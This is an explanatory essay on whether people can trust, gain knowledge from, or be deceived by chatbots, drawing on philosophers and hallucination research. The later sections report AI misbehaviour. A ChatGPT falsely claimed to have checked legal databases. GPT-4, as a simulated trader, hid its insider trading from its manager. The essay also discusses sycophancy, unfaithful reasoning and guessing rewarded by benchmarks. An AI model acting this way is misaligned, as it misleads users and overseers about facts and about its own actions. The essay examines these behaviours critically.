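Hawley's chapter *Trust and Distrust* argues that distrust differs from non-reliance much as trust differs from reliance. When we trust or distrust someone, we take them to have a commitment. If we trust them, we expect them to meet it, and if we distrust them, we don't count on them to meet it.

If chatbots have no commitments, distrusting one is as much a category mistake as trusting one. The goodwill account leads to the same conclusion. If distrust means expecting ill will, a chatbot has none to expect. If it only means not expecting goodwill, then people also distrust their kettles, which is implausible. The title of Pritchard's article also sounds odd if it refers to the kind of trust people place in each other, since nobody calls a thermometer untrustworthy for having no beliefs about the weather. The title better fits his other argument, which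 treats the chatbot as an object like a parachute.

Viehoff thinks that critics of "trustworthy AI" have overlooked how reserving the concept of trust for agents limits people's ability to distrust anything else. How much people would lose depends on whether they need distrust to be critical, and often doubt is enough. A cook who suspects her kitchen scales can test them with an unopened one-kilogram bag of sugar, or buy new ones, without supposing that the scales owe her anything. The woman can likewise look up a doubtful answer or stop using the chatbot.

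Doubting a chatbot's answers doesn't mean accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But if the chatbot kept recommending a brand of painkiller whose maker paid the developer, a user could object to more than inaccuracy, and Hawley could say that she rightly distrusts the company. Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful stance toward particular uses of AI that also considers people and their interests. However, a user often can't tell whether an answer is wrong by accident or because somebody profits from it. The looser sense of distrust, a confident negative expectation, covers both cases and doesn't require her to know whom to accuse. That is a good practical reason to keep applying the word to chatbots, even if philosophers may want her to specify what she means by it.

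### Trust as no longer asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen rejects the first premise. On his account, as Viehoff describes it, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do what they need, and to deflect questions about whether it will. People can take this attitude toward a friend, a climbing rope or the ground under their feet, so they can literally trust a rope.

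On the first night, when she was uneasy and the pharmacies were shut, the woman relied on the chatbot without trusting it in this sense. If by the third month she takes its word about medicines and no longer thinks to check, she trusts it. Luhmann would have called this change a slide from trust into confidence. Nguyen's account also allows for distrust, which means actively questioning whether something will do what it is supposed to do. The woman may have distrusted the chatbot on the first night even as she acted on its answer. A person can also hold a neutral attitude between trust and distrust, open to questioning or not as the situation suggests.

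Nguyen's account focuses on the moment when people stop checking, which is when a fluent mistake can do the most harm. Its critics say that it misclassifies people. On this account, Kant's neighbours would have trusted him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, although Baier introduced them as people who merely relied on him. Viehoff also reports Gordon's objection that some people seem to trust while they monitor. For instance, a ward sister who must countersign every dose may completely trust the nurse who prepared it. Viehoff considers the possibility that the word "trust" covers two attitudes that usually occur together, and suspects that this would leave no single concept for either side to defend.

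His own method is to ask which concept it would be best for people to have. He finds that either would work as long as everybody used it knowingly, but that mixing them is dangerous. Someone who starts to say "trust" about a chatbot because she has stopped checking it may also come to expect care from it, which only makes sense between people.

### Trustworthiness as doing what a thing is for

Nguyen describes trust as an attitude, which a thing may or may not deserve. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, to whom Pritchard refers readers for a general framework for assessing AI, start from trustworthiness instead. They deny that it must come from a psychological trait such as goodwill. A thing with a function can meet or fail a standard without having motives. A heart ought to pump blood, and a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke. On their view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent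 that it is disposed to do what its function requires. This would explain why a checklist for a diagnostic tool should differ from one for a translation program. Distrust also makes sense on this view, as an expectation that the system will fail at its task.

The account works well for a program that only checks drug interactions, but a chatbot's function is harder to identify. If its function is to inform people correctly, a false answer about ibuprofen counts against its trustworthiness, but if its function is to produce answers that people rate highly, a pleasant false reassurance might fulfil it perfectly. Paaßen and colleagues observe that people use large language models far beyond the purpose for which developers trained them, so the ordinary notion of reliability no longer works. One could instead judge a system by the purpose for which the company offers it, which would hold a "health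 assistant" to a higher standard than a general chatbot. Even then, a system can fulfil its function very well and still be bad for its users. A chatbot whose function was to keep people talking would be trustworthy for that purpose, but it would not help a woman who wanted a short answer so that she could sleep.

### Trust in the people behind the program

Many defenders of the category-mistake argument think that people who talk of trusting a technology really trust its makers, just as someone who walks across a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. Freiman distinguishes a strong version of this view, on which only people and institutions are trusted, from a weak one, on which the technology is trusted and a closer look shows that humans are too. Philip Nickel takes a middle position. He holds that the woman really does trust the chatbot, because she gives it discretion over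 something she values and expects it to serve its purpose, but that responsibility and blame go to its designers. Viehoff doubts that she can trust the chatbot while blaming the people who made it. He argues that if she feels betrayed by the engineers, then she trusted them rather than the chatbot.

On Hawley's account, the company must also have committed itself to something. Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that her arguments put the burden of proof on the other side, and responds with his own commitments account. Companies plainly make some commitments, since they sign contracts and courts enforce them. It is less clear what an AI company commits itself to about any particular answer. OpenAI has warned on its website that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate,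 untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times", as quoted in the article in The Conversation. Read strictly, this is a refusal to give the guarantee that would make trust fitting. But the same companies invite people to ask their chatbots questions, and a restaurant would still be responsible for its cooking if its menu warned that some dishes may be off.

All of this applies even if the woman has never thought about the company. People trust their water supplier for years without thinking about it, and they notice their trust only when the water turns brown.

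### Trust that passes through the chatbot

In *Trust and generative AI* (2024), Zhu denies that users either trust or distrust these systems, but for different reasons from Hawley's. Zhu draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people understand the world by moving and acting in it with their bodies, before they form judgements about it. Zhu therefore treats trust as a style of engaging with the world, marked by openness, or a readiness to reorganise one's life in response to what one meets. This openness comes before any judgement about whether a particular person or machine is reliable.

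A chatbot answers in conversation and isn't limited to one task, so users treat it as something like another person. Talking with it becomes practice for dealing with the world, and can make the user more or less open to the world. Someone who has discussed her symptoms with a chatbot may bring better questions to the pharmacist, or may stop going. Zhu concludes that the chatbot mediates the user's trust rather than being its object.

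Heersmink and colleagues also describe how users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", more than an object but less than a person. It writes "I", takes follow-up questions and seems to understand even badly phrased requests. They conclude that this can lead some users to trust its output without warrant. The two conclusions are compatible, since a person can trust a thing that also shapes how she trusts in general. Zhu's claim about rehearsal is partly about how conversations with chatbots affect people afterwards, and only studies of users could show how often it is true. The claim also doesn't help the woman decide whether to believe the answer about ibuprofen.

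### When the user feels betrayed

Suppose the chatbot told her that ibuprofen was fine, and she is now in hospital and feels betrayed. If trust requires goodwill or commitment, she is as mistaken as someone who feels betrayed by a garden sprinkler, an example from the article in The Conversation. Pritchard would agree, and would attribute her feeling to the ELIZA effect. On this view, she needs to correct her picture of the chatbot, because there is nobody to forgive. But if Cappelen and Dever were right about what language models are, she would have to ask whether the chatbot had made any commitment to her, as she might ask about a stranger who gave her bad directions.

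If she trusted the company, her resentment can be entirely fitting, but she needs to name the commitment the company broke. This is easier if the company advertised the chatbot for medical questions than if she ignored a warning on the screen. On a function-based account, she can complain that the chatbot ought to have got the answer right, much as she could complain that a smoke alarm ought to have gone off when it didn't. She has to show only that the chatbot failed to do what it was for, not that anyone wronged her.

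Nguyen's account comes closest to justifying the feeling of betrayal. Viehoff gives the example of a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert. Her reaction goes beyond disappointment because she had stopped distinguishing the bow from her own playing, and it suddenly failed. He suggests that this abrupt reversal is the core of betrayed trust and that heated resentment is optional, since a teacher who trusted a student to keep an appointment may be only slightly annoyed when the student misses it. If so, a chatbot can betray its user in a thin sense that implies no moral wrong. This sense may be too thin, since people also experience an abrupt reversal when a chair collapses under them, and few would call that a betrayal.

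On Zhu's account, any damage would show in what she does next. If she comes home from hospital and no longer believes the pharmacist, who has always advised her correctly, she has lost a good source of advice because of the chatbot's mistake.

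## Does believing a chatbot give you knowledge?

The woman with the bad back got a true answer about ibuprofen and believed it, but a true belief isn't enough for knowledge. Someone who picks the winning horse at random may believe something true, but only by luck. Whether the woman knows that ibuprofen can make her tablets less effective depends on how she came to believe it, and she just read it in a chat window.

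### Witnesses and instruments

One way to learn from a source is through testimony, where a speaker is responsible for what they say. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. He believes it, and assumes that the student knows where they are from and is being sincere.

People can learn from an instrument without it being sincere. A thermometer shows 39 degrees because the patient's heat acts on a sensor and the manufacturer has checked the scale against known temperatures. To rely on the reading, a nurse only needs reason to think that it changes with the temperature.

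A chatbot resembles a witness because it answers in sentences and takes follow-up questions, but if Pritchard is right that it has no beliefs, it can't be sincere. It also differs from an ordinary instrument. Its answer to a question about kidneys, for example, is based on what people have written about kidneys and how often, rather than on a sensor reading. A manufacturer can't state a margin of error for it either, because, as Magnus points out, the error rate depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the models. When a well-known wrong answer disappears, users can't tell whether the model has improved or someone has patched that one answer.

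### Treating a chatbot as a witness anyway

Some philosophers have responded by adjusting the concepts. Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for an output that states or implies something, that an algorithm delivers with no human directly involved, and that strikes the reader much as human testimony would. Rico Hauswald widened the idea of an epistemic authority to cover anything that gives strong enough signs that a statement is true. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, finds Freiman's definition too narrow and Hauswald's too broad. If a student generates several essays with chatbots and submits the best, the essay may not count as AI-testimony because a human chose it, though her professor could still learn something from it. Hauswald's definition would count a tree's rings as an authority on the tree's age.

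Bell would keep the concepts as they are and reason about a chatbot as if it were a human witness, much as chemists reason about molecules using ball-and-stick models. The method has three conditions, adapted from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The chatbot must share some observable features with the witness, those features must be what gives the witness the property in question, and no known difference between the two may interfere. For example, a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree can consider their track records, their biases and what other experts think. Bell argues that the same considerations apply when choosing between two AI systems, because none of them depends on sincerity.

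Track records seem to carry over, but agreement carries over less well because two chatbots that learned from much the same web pages may make the same mistake. Bell also concedes that the method isn't designed for "hard" questions. One such question is what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief, which is close to what the woman needs to know.

In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies existing theories of expertise and testimony directly to language models and concludes that a model can be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary witness. A model can have at most eight of the eleven marks by which laypeople might recognise a credible expert, such as track record and teaching ability. DuVall counts an expert with even one mark as minimally credible, which is a low bar.

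If a chatbot is treated as an ordinary witness, theories of when a hearer may believe a speaker apply to it. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. In Elizabeth Fricker's version, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said something, and DuVall argues that a chatbot offers no tone of voice, body language or motive to go on. Anti-reductionists let the hearer believe the speaker unless something counts against doing so, but DuVall argues that the way a model builds its answer from probabilities might always count against it. Jennifer Lackey combines the two approaches and adds that the surroundings must be suitable. In her example, a man asks which city he is in and happens to ask the only honest person in Smithville. The answer is true, but it doesn't give him knowledge, because anyone else there would have lied. DuVall thinks language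 models are wrong on so many topics that their users are in a similar position.

This split between expert and witness is easier to understand given that expertise is always in some field. DuVall expects users to check each model in each field, whereas people believe an ordinary witness on any subject. A user who has good evidence of a model's record on drug interactions already has the positive reasons that reductionists ask for. DuVall also says that models always give an answer, so users learn little from the fact that one has answered. The test results below show that some models no longer always answer.

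### How people judge an unfamiliar source

Magnus asks whether the usual ways of judging a stranger's claim work on a chatbot. He considers five, beginning with authority. He thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of what people say but no model of the world they are talking about. He compares it to a program that learned chess from game transcripts and chess gossip. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Researchers have found that a language model trained only on games of Othello does represent the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot was also trained on discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*, which can influence its moves. But a chatbot could be influenced by those discussions and still represent the board.

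Readers also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the subject together. A chatbot can write like a physicist even when the physics is wrong, and how confident it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Readers can reject some of a chatbot's answers because the content is implausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, a mistake that is clear from the name itself. However, being able to reject absurd answers in this way doesn't give a reader any reason to accept the plausible ones.

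A more careful reader tests a source on what she already knows and, if it does well, believes it about the rest, a method Magnus calls calibration. When he asked ChatGPT about the same thesis at the start of a conversation, it said it had no information. But if he first asked about a related, much-discussed argument, it could answer well and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. Its good answer about the argument probably helped bring on the bad paragraphs about the thesis.

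The remaining option is cross-checking, but Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Cross-checking against traditional sources works better, but Magnus wonders why anyone who does that would consult the chatbot at all. One reason is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The woman might never have thought to look up whether painkillers affect blood pressure tablets, but once the chatbot has mentioned it, she can check in a minute.

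Magnus adapts a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins and asks users to have a reason for trusting a chatbot that they could explain clearly. He doesn't claim to have proved that nobody should ever trust one. His example comes from the ChatGPT of 2023, and a current model's good record in a particular field might be such a reason.

### A parachute that nearly fails

Pritchard grants that generative AI is usually right, but denies that people can gain knowledge by trusting it. He distinguishes reliability, which is how often a source gets things right, from safety, which depends on how easily it could have got them wrong. A thrill-seeker hanging off a penthouse and a neighbour watching television indoors may both avoid falling to their deaths, but only the neighbour is safe, because the thrill-seeker could easily have lost his grip.

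A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable in this sense. But a design flaw might make it nearly jam on every jump, so that even when it opens, it could easily have failed. Pritchard says nobody should trust such a parachute, and that this is why parachutists carry a reserve. With the reserve, the system as a whole can't easily fail.

He then applies the idea to belief. A man who concludes from the long odds that his lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he doesn't know it, because a few coloured balls could easily have fallen differently. If he reads the result in a respected newspaper, he does know, since newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. The difference helps explain why it would seem unreasonable to tear up a ticket before the draw on the grounds that it was bound to lose.

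For Pritchard, then, a person knows something only if the belief, formed in the same way, could not easily have been false. (Some philosophers, such as Stephen Hetherington, hold that knowledge can include luck.) Pritchard argues that beliefs based only on generative AI fail this test because of what Johan Fredrikzon calls its "epistemic indifference". Its answers are usually accurate because it imitates people who know the subject, but it produces them without regard to whether they are true, so it can easily produce a false one. If the woman's only ground for her belief is that the chatbot said so, she lacks knowledge even though the belief is true. If she also checks the answer against something independent, she can come to know it. Pritchard advises using generative AI with this kind of care.

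### Why models guess

Whether a language model could easily be wrong depends partly on what causes its errors. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

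Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, and they assume for the sake of argument that the training text contains no errors. They compare writing valid statements with the apparently easier task of sorting valid statements from plausible errors, in a test that contains half of each. A model can do the sorting with the same probabilities it uses for writing, by accepting any statement whose probability is above a threshold of one divided by the number of plausible errors. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly. If it gives a false statement a high probability, it will sometimes write it. If it gives a true statement too low a probability, the missing probability goes elsewhere, and mostly to falsehoods, because there are far more of them. The result is a minimum error rate:

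error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this stage.

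If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. It misclassifies about half of the test statements, so the formula puts its error rate close to 100% if it names a date. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text indicates how many are missing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A model can also fail when there is a pattern to learn but it has learned it badly. One model, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three in each of ten trials.

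A model could avoid all such errors by always saying that it doesn't know. The second part of the explanation is that later training and testing discourage this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10% sure of a date therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by saying it doesn't know. As a result, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues would rather change the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty than have researchers add further specialised tests for hallucination.

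### How often current models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already scores this way. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The best model at the time scored 4.8 out of 100, and only three scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with a score of 44.

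The table breaks down the responses of three 2026 models. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Artificial Analysis' April ranking, and those for the other two models come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set launched in October. The remaining figures are calculated from the published scores, so all are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
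| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but someone who believes every full answer would be wrong about one time in four with Claude and one time in fourteen with Gemini. Gemini is wrong less often because it declines to answer far more often. When another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. These results show that developers can greatly reduce guessing, as the explanation by Kalai and colleagues would suggest.

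None of these figures is an error rate for everyday questions, because the benchmark is designed to test specialised facts, and version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Error rates on practical tasks can be much lower, though they don't always improve over time. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages each one named didn't exist. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in a similar 2024 study. All five models are older or smaller than those in the table.

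### Could the answer easily have been false?

Pritchard's parachute isn't quite a fair test of the difference between reliability and safety, because a 1% chance of death would put most people off whatever its cause. A more useful test compares two batches of parachutes that both fail once in a hundred jumps. In one batch, every parachute nearly jams every time. In the other, ninety-nine are sound and one has its lines sewn together. Someone who jumps with a sound parachute from the second batch is safe in Pritchard's sense, even if she can't tell that it is sound. For chatbots, then, the important question is whether errors are spread over all questions or concentrated in some.

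Every chatbot answer carries some risk of error. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that a model that gives every possible text some probability must sometimes produce false ones. If a different random draw of words counts as something that could easily have happened, like a different draw of lottery balls, then no answer from such a model is safe, even if the model goes wrong only once in a billion times. But this standard would exclude far more than chatbots, including newspapers, which occasionally misprint lottery numbers, probably more often than a given ticket wins the jackpot. Developers can also turn off the randomness without making the model any better informed.

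A better way to separate the newspaper from the long odds is to ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would have printed other numbers, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if ibuprofen were harmless with lisinopril, pharmacologists would have written that, and the chatbot would probably have repeated it to the woman. But the model would have made much the same guess about a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text, whatever the true date. Many answers about common drugs therefore pass this test, while many about obscure facts fail it.

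*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes "factual instability", in which a model answers a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another. If the woman could easily have phrased her question in a way that drew a false answer, her belief isn't safe after all. She could partly test this by rephrasing the question, although a model can also repeat the same mistake however she asks.

This suggests that safety varies from question to question, while Pritchard gives one verdict for generative AI as a whole. He could reply that indifference to truth affects every answer, but a thermometer, to which he compares generative AI, is also indifferent to truth, and people learn temperatures from it. He also treats human experts' errors as different in kind because experts try to be accurate. Yet a conscientious pharmacist at the end of a double shift could easily misread a label. If safety means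 that error could not easily have happened, her good intentions don't make her answer safe, and some experts' answers will sometimes be unsafe.

He cites chatbots' readiness to withdraw false statements as evidence of indifference, but this proves little if they withdraw true ones just as readily. If so, a user who challenges a correct answer may lose knowledge she had. Chatbots also don't always back down. The lawyers' ChatGPT said that cases it had invented were real. The work on scoring suggests a more exact description than indifference, which is that training that rewards only right answers gives a model an incentive to be right but no incentive to stay silent when it would otherwise be wrong.

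So the woman may well know that ibuprofen can make her tablets less effective, if the answer was stable and was based on plenty of good text. If she had asked about a rare drug, an equally confident answer might have been a guess. Pritchard's argument doesn't rule out knowledge in the first case, but Magnus's problem remains, because she can't tell from the answer which case she is in.

### What search and links change

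A chatbot that searches the web can find facts that were rare or missing in its training text. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis still applies, because the chatbot can guess when a search turns up nothing useful. It can also claim more than its search results support. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-5.4, with web search, had to say whether AI systems reached 90% on a coding test by June 2025. It relied on a forecast to answer yes, although the results it cited showed a top score of about 85%. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

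A link helps only if the woman opens it. If she finds the drug regulator's own warning there, her belief gains the independent support that Pritchard asks for, which works like the reserve parachute. If two parachutes each fail once in a hundred jumps and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only once in ten thousand. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the same careless person packed both. This is a good reason to open the regulator's page rather than ask a second chatbot, which may share the first one's faults.

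## In what ways do generative AI systems deceive and manipulate people?

The woman will open the regulator's page only if she thinks the chatbot's answer needs checking, and the chatbot can mislead her about that as well as about ibuprofen. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Judith Simon summarises her 2025 journal article on four forms of deception by generative AI. Users can be wrong about whether they are dealing with a human being, what the system can do, what a generated text or picture seems to show, and what kind of tool they are using. Each mistake can lead people to trust something they shouldn't, and when they find out, they may also stop trusting things that deserve trust.

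### Four things to be wrong about

A man thinks he is writing to a psychotherapist, but a program is replying. While he is fooled, he credits it with understanding, which probably makes him believe its advice more readily. If he finds out, at best he will trust the program about as much as its abilities warrant. He may instead lose trust in the clinic that used it, or start to wonder whether anyone who writes to him is human. This form of deception is old, and Alan Turing's test made it the criterion of machine intelligence. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) suggests that people now run small Turing tests every day on social media profiles, books, students and employees that may be fake.

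The second form can affect people who know they are talking to a program. Users of ELIZA in the 1960s credited it with empathy even when they knew it was simple software. Someone who thinks a chatbot understands him may also expect it to care about him, as a therapist would. Simon considers it obvious that current systems have no empathy or consciousness, and cites John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that language models have beliefs, it doesn't follow that a chatbot cares about its users.

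The third form is deception through generated content, such as a deepfake (a realistic fake video, picture or recording of a person) or a scientific paper with invented references. One harm is that people believe the fakes. Another is that they learn such fakes exist and begin to doubt genuine recordings and papers, so politicians, journalists and scientists lose people's trust whether or not they deserved it.

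In the fourth form, people misunderstand what the system does. Companies presented ChatGPT as the future of search, although a language model generates its text and doesn't look it up. The woman may read the answer about ibuprofen as if it came from a pharmacist-approved leaflet. Simon also gives the example of someone who searches their own email with a generative tool and can't be sure that the message it "found" existed before. Since many chatbots now search the web, a user who thinks that every chatbot makes things up is also mistaken.

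### Does deception need a deceiver?

The person behind a deepfake usually wants people to believe it. But the woman could mistake a generated sentence for a quotation without anyone wanting her to. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a belief that one knows or believes to be false, so in that case nobody would have deceived her.

Simon drops the requirement of intent. She argues that the harm is the same without it, that outsiders often can't tell what anyone intended, and that a broader concept makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She compares this to discrimination law, which distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Suppose an employer hires only people over 1.80 metres for desk jobs. To prove disparate treatment, a rejected woman has to show that the employer meant to keep women out. To prove disparate impact,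 she can start from the fact that the rule excludes far more women than men.

The analogy supports less than it seems to, because American employment law lets an employer defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it, as a fire service might with a strength test. Under a similar standard for chatbots, a company would count as deceiving people only if it could have avoided misleading them at a reasonable cost. Without such a limit, every honest error would count as deception, and Simon concedes that her usage blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. Negligence also covers much of what she wants, since a company can be responsible for careless harm without having deceived anyone.

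Pritchard objects to this usage and thinks it has confused the debate. In his view, deceit requires motives and other sophisticated psychological states that generative AI appears to lack. He adds that a deceiver would not back down as readily as chatbots do, though the lawyers' ChatGPT did not back down. He allows that a chatbot might be trying to deceive and doing it badly, but finds it much more plausible that it isn't trying to.

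*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think about it. The definition does not depend on what the speaker believes or wants, and a true statement can meet it.

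For a yes-or-no question, the definition can be applied by comparing probabilities. Suppose the woman thinks it 50% likely that ibuprofen interferes with her tablets, but would think it 95% likely if she had read everything and had time to reflect. An answer that lowers her estimate to 10% is deceptive because it moves her from 45 points away from her considered estimate to 85. An answer can also be deceptive by moving her too far in the right direction. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that one tablet will harm her, and would settle on 10% after reflection, an alarming answer that raises her estimate to 60% leaves her 50 points away instead of 5.

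The three positions lead to different conclusions if the chatbot tells the woman that it has checked a drug database and that ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, when it has checked nothing and nobody at the company wanted it to make that claim.

- For Simon, the chatbot has deceived her about the drug and about its own function, because she takes a generated sentence for the result of a search. The company may have to answer for both.
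- For Pritchard, nobody has deceived her. The system produced a false sentence without regard to its truth, and her mistake was to trust it.
- For Tarsney, the answer is deceptive about ibuprofen, because the evidence is public and she would reject the answer if she had seen it. The claim about the database is harder to classify, since only the company may have a record of what the program did. He proposes that AI-generated content should carry the name of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output, which would make at least part of that record available to her.

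They agree on what happened but differ over what to call it, and the choice of term has consequences. Tarsney wants stricter rules for AI than for people, because human societies tolerate a good deal of mild deception. For example, a lawyer may tell a jury that she is confident of her client's innocence when she isn't. This is tolerable because listeners expect it and allow for it, and because speakers are seldom much cleverer than their audience. These conditions may not hold for a system that writes to millions of people at once.

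His definition has an awkward result. Semi-ideal conditions assume that people have information and time, but not that they reason well. If a man would still believe a conspiracy theory after reading everything, a chatbot that talked him out of it would be deceiving him. Tarsney chose this standard deliberately, so that developers and regulators would not get to decide what it is rational for others to believe. For example, he does not want to permit a system to conceal evidence of vaccine side effects to strengthen the justified belief that vaccines are safe. Much of the disagreement about paternalism is over whether it is worse to permit such concealment or to count the chatbot's correction as deception.

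### When a model misreports what it did

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises a different objection to the broad definitions. They group simple errors with the deception that most worries safety researchers, in which a system behaves well under test and pursues other goals in use. He reserves "strategic deception" for cases in which a system causes a false belief, represents the truth, and acts as it does because it aims to cause that belief and represents its behaviour as a way to do so. These representations and aims need only guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do. On this view even a thermostat has such states, though very limited ones.

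By that standard, the invented database check is probably an error, since nothing suggests that the chatbot represented ibuprofen as dangerous and aimed to hide it. One of the experiments that Berger cites comes closer to deception. Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, act as a stock trader in a simulation. It received an inside tip, traded on it despite being told that management disapproved, and then concealed the real reason from its manager. Because the model had used the tip itself, it is hard to attribute the concealment to missing information. The setting was artificial and put the model under pressure to make money, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often.

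Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call this kind of case strategic deception and treat it as the central example. They also include sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and imitation, in which a model repeats common human errors from its training text. A fourth type is unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer. They grant that the last three are less clear cases of deception. Unfaithful reasoning still matters to ordinary users, because many of them judge an answer by the reasons given for it. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. If a chatbot recommended paracetamol because the woman's question hinted that she preferred it, but explained the choice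 by kidney function alone, the explanation could be misleading even if the advice was good.

A 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, describes deception by AI as an "empirically demonstrated risk" and no longer a speculative one. It takes its definition from research on animal signals, where biologists say that an orchid deceives a wasp by resembling a female, without implying that the orchid intends to. The survey also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it. Experiments in which some models deceived under some conditions can't establish that deception is inevitable, but they are a good reason to test the next model before trusting its reports about itself.

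### Drawn in with open eyes

Other deceptions, at the opposite extreme, are not hidden, and users more or less agree to them. The media scholar Simone Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, calls these deceptions banal and defines them as deceptive mechanisms so built into the normal working of a medium that people can't tell them apart from the medium itself. His clearest example is film, in which a projector shows a series of still pictures but viewers see movement. Viewers have to accept this illusion to enjoy the film.

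Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa work in a similar way. Few owners believe the voice belongs to a real woman, but it makes the device easier to fit into a household, and each owner imagines a personality from a few cues. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, may become strongly attached to it even though they know it is software. Natale therefore describes users as actively exploiting their own capacity to be deceived for the comfort or pleasure it brings. He also thinks they overestimate their control.

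People who know they are talking to a chatbot may still be deceived, because they can hold false beliefs that conflict with that knowledge. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) reports Marchegiani's argument that such users may still apply the wrong social norms to the chatbot. For instance, someone may hesitate to contradict a chatbot that has been friendly for half an hour, or assume that it would have mentioned anything important, as they reasonably might with a friend. Natale goes further and doubts that belief is all-or-nothing in such cases. Followers of an influencer, for example, know that a team has staged the photographs and still feel that they know the person.

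In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), Zhan and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They argue that banal deception comes from how designers arrange the setting to play on people's biases, not from a mental act by the AI system. One such bias is the "truth default", the habit of taking what one hears as true until something seems off. In their study of how people perceive deceptive behaviour by language models, over-simplified answers were the most frequent kind, at about 54%. This is a broad use of "deceptive", since any useful answer to a layperson simplifies. For example, an answer that paracetamol is "usually safer" leaves out liver disease and heavy drinking, an omission that is harmless for most readers but dangerous for a few.

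Small features of the display can add to the effect. Natale mentions the choice to show ChatGPT's answers word by word, as if someone were spelling them out. This is partly justified because the model does generate its text piece by piece, but dots that suggest someone is typing are harder to justify.

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, extend the concept of banal deception to chatbots, aiming to fill a gap in consumer protection. Regulators have learned to look for "dark patterns", interface tricks such as a cancel button that is almost impossible to find. An inspector can record such a button in a single screenshot, but not a friendly manner that slowly makes someone dependent on a chatbot, so Narwane and colleagues propose audits that follow conversations over a long period.

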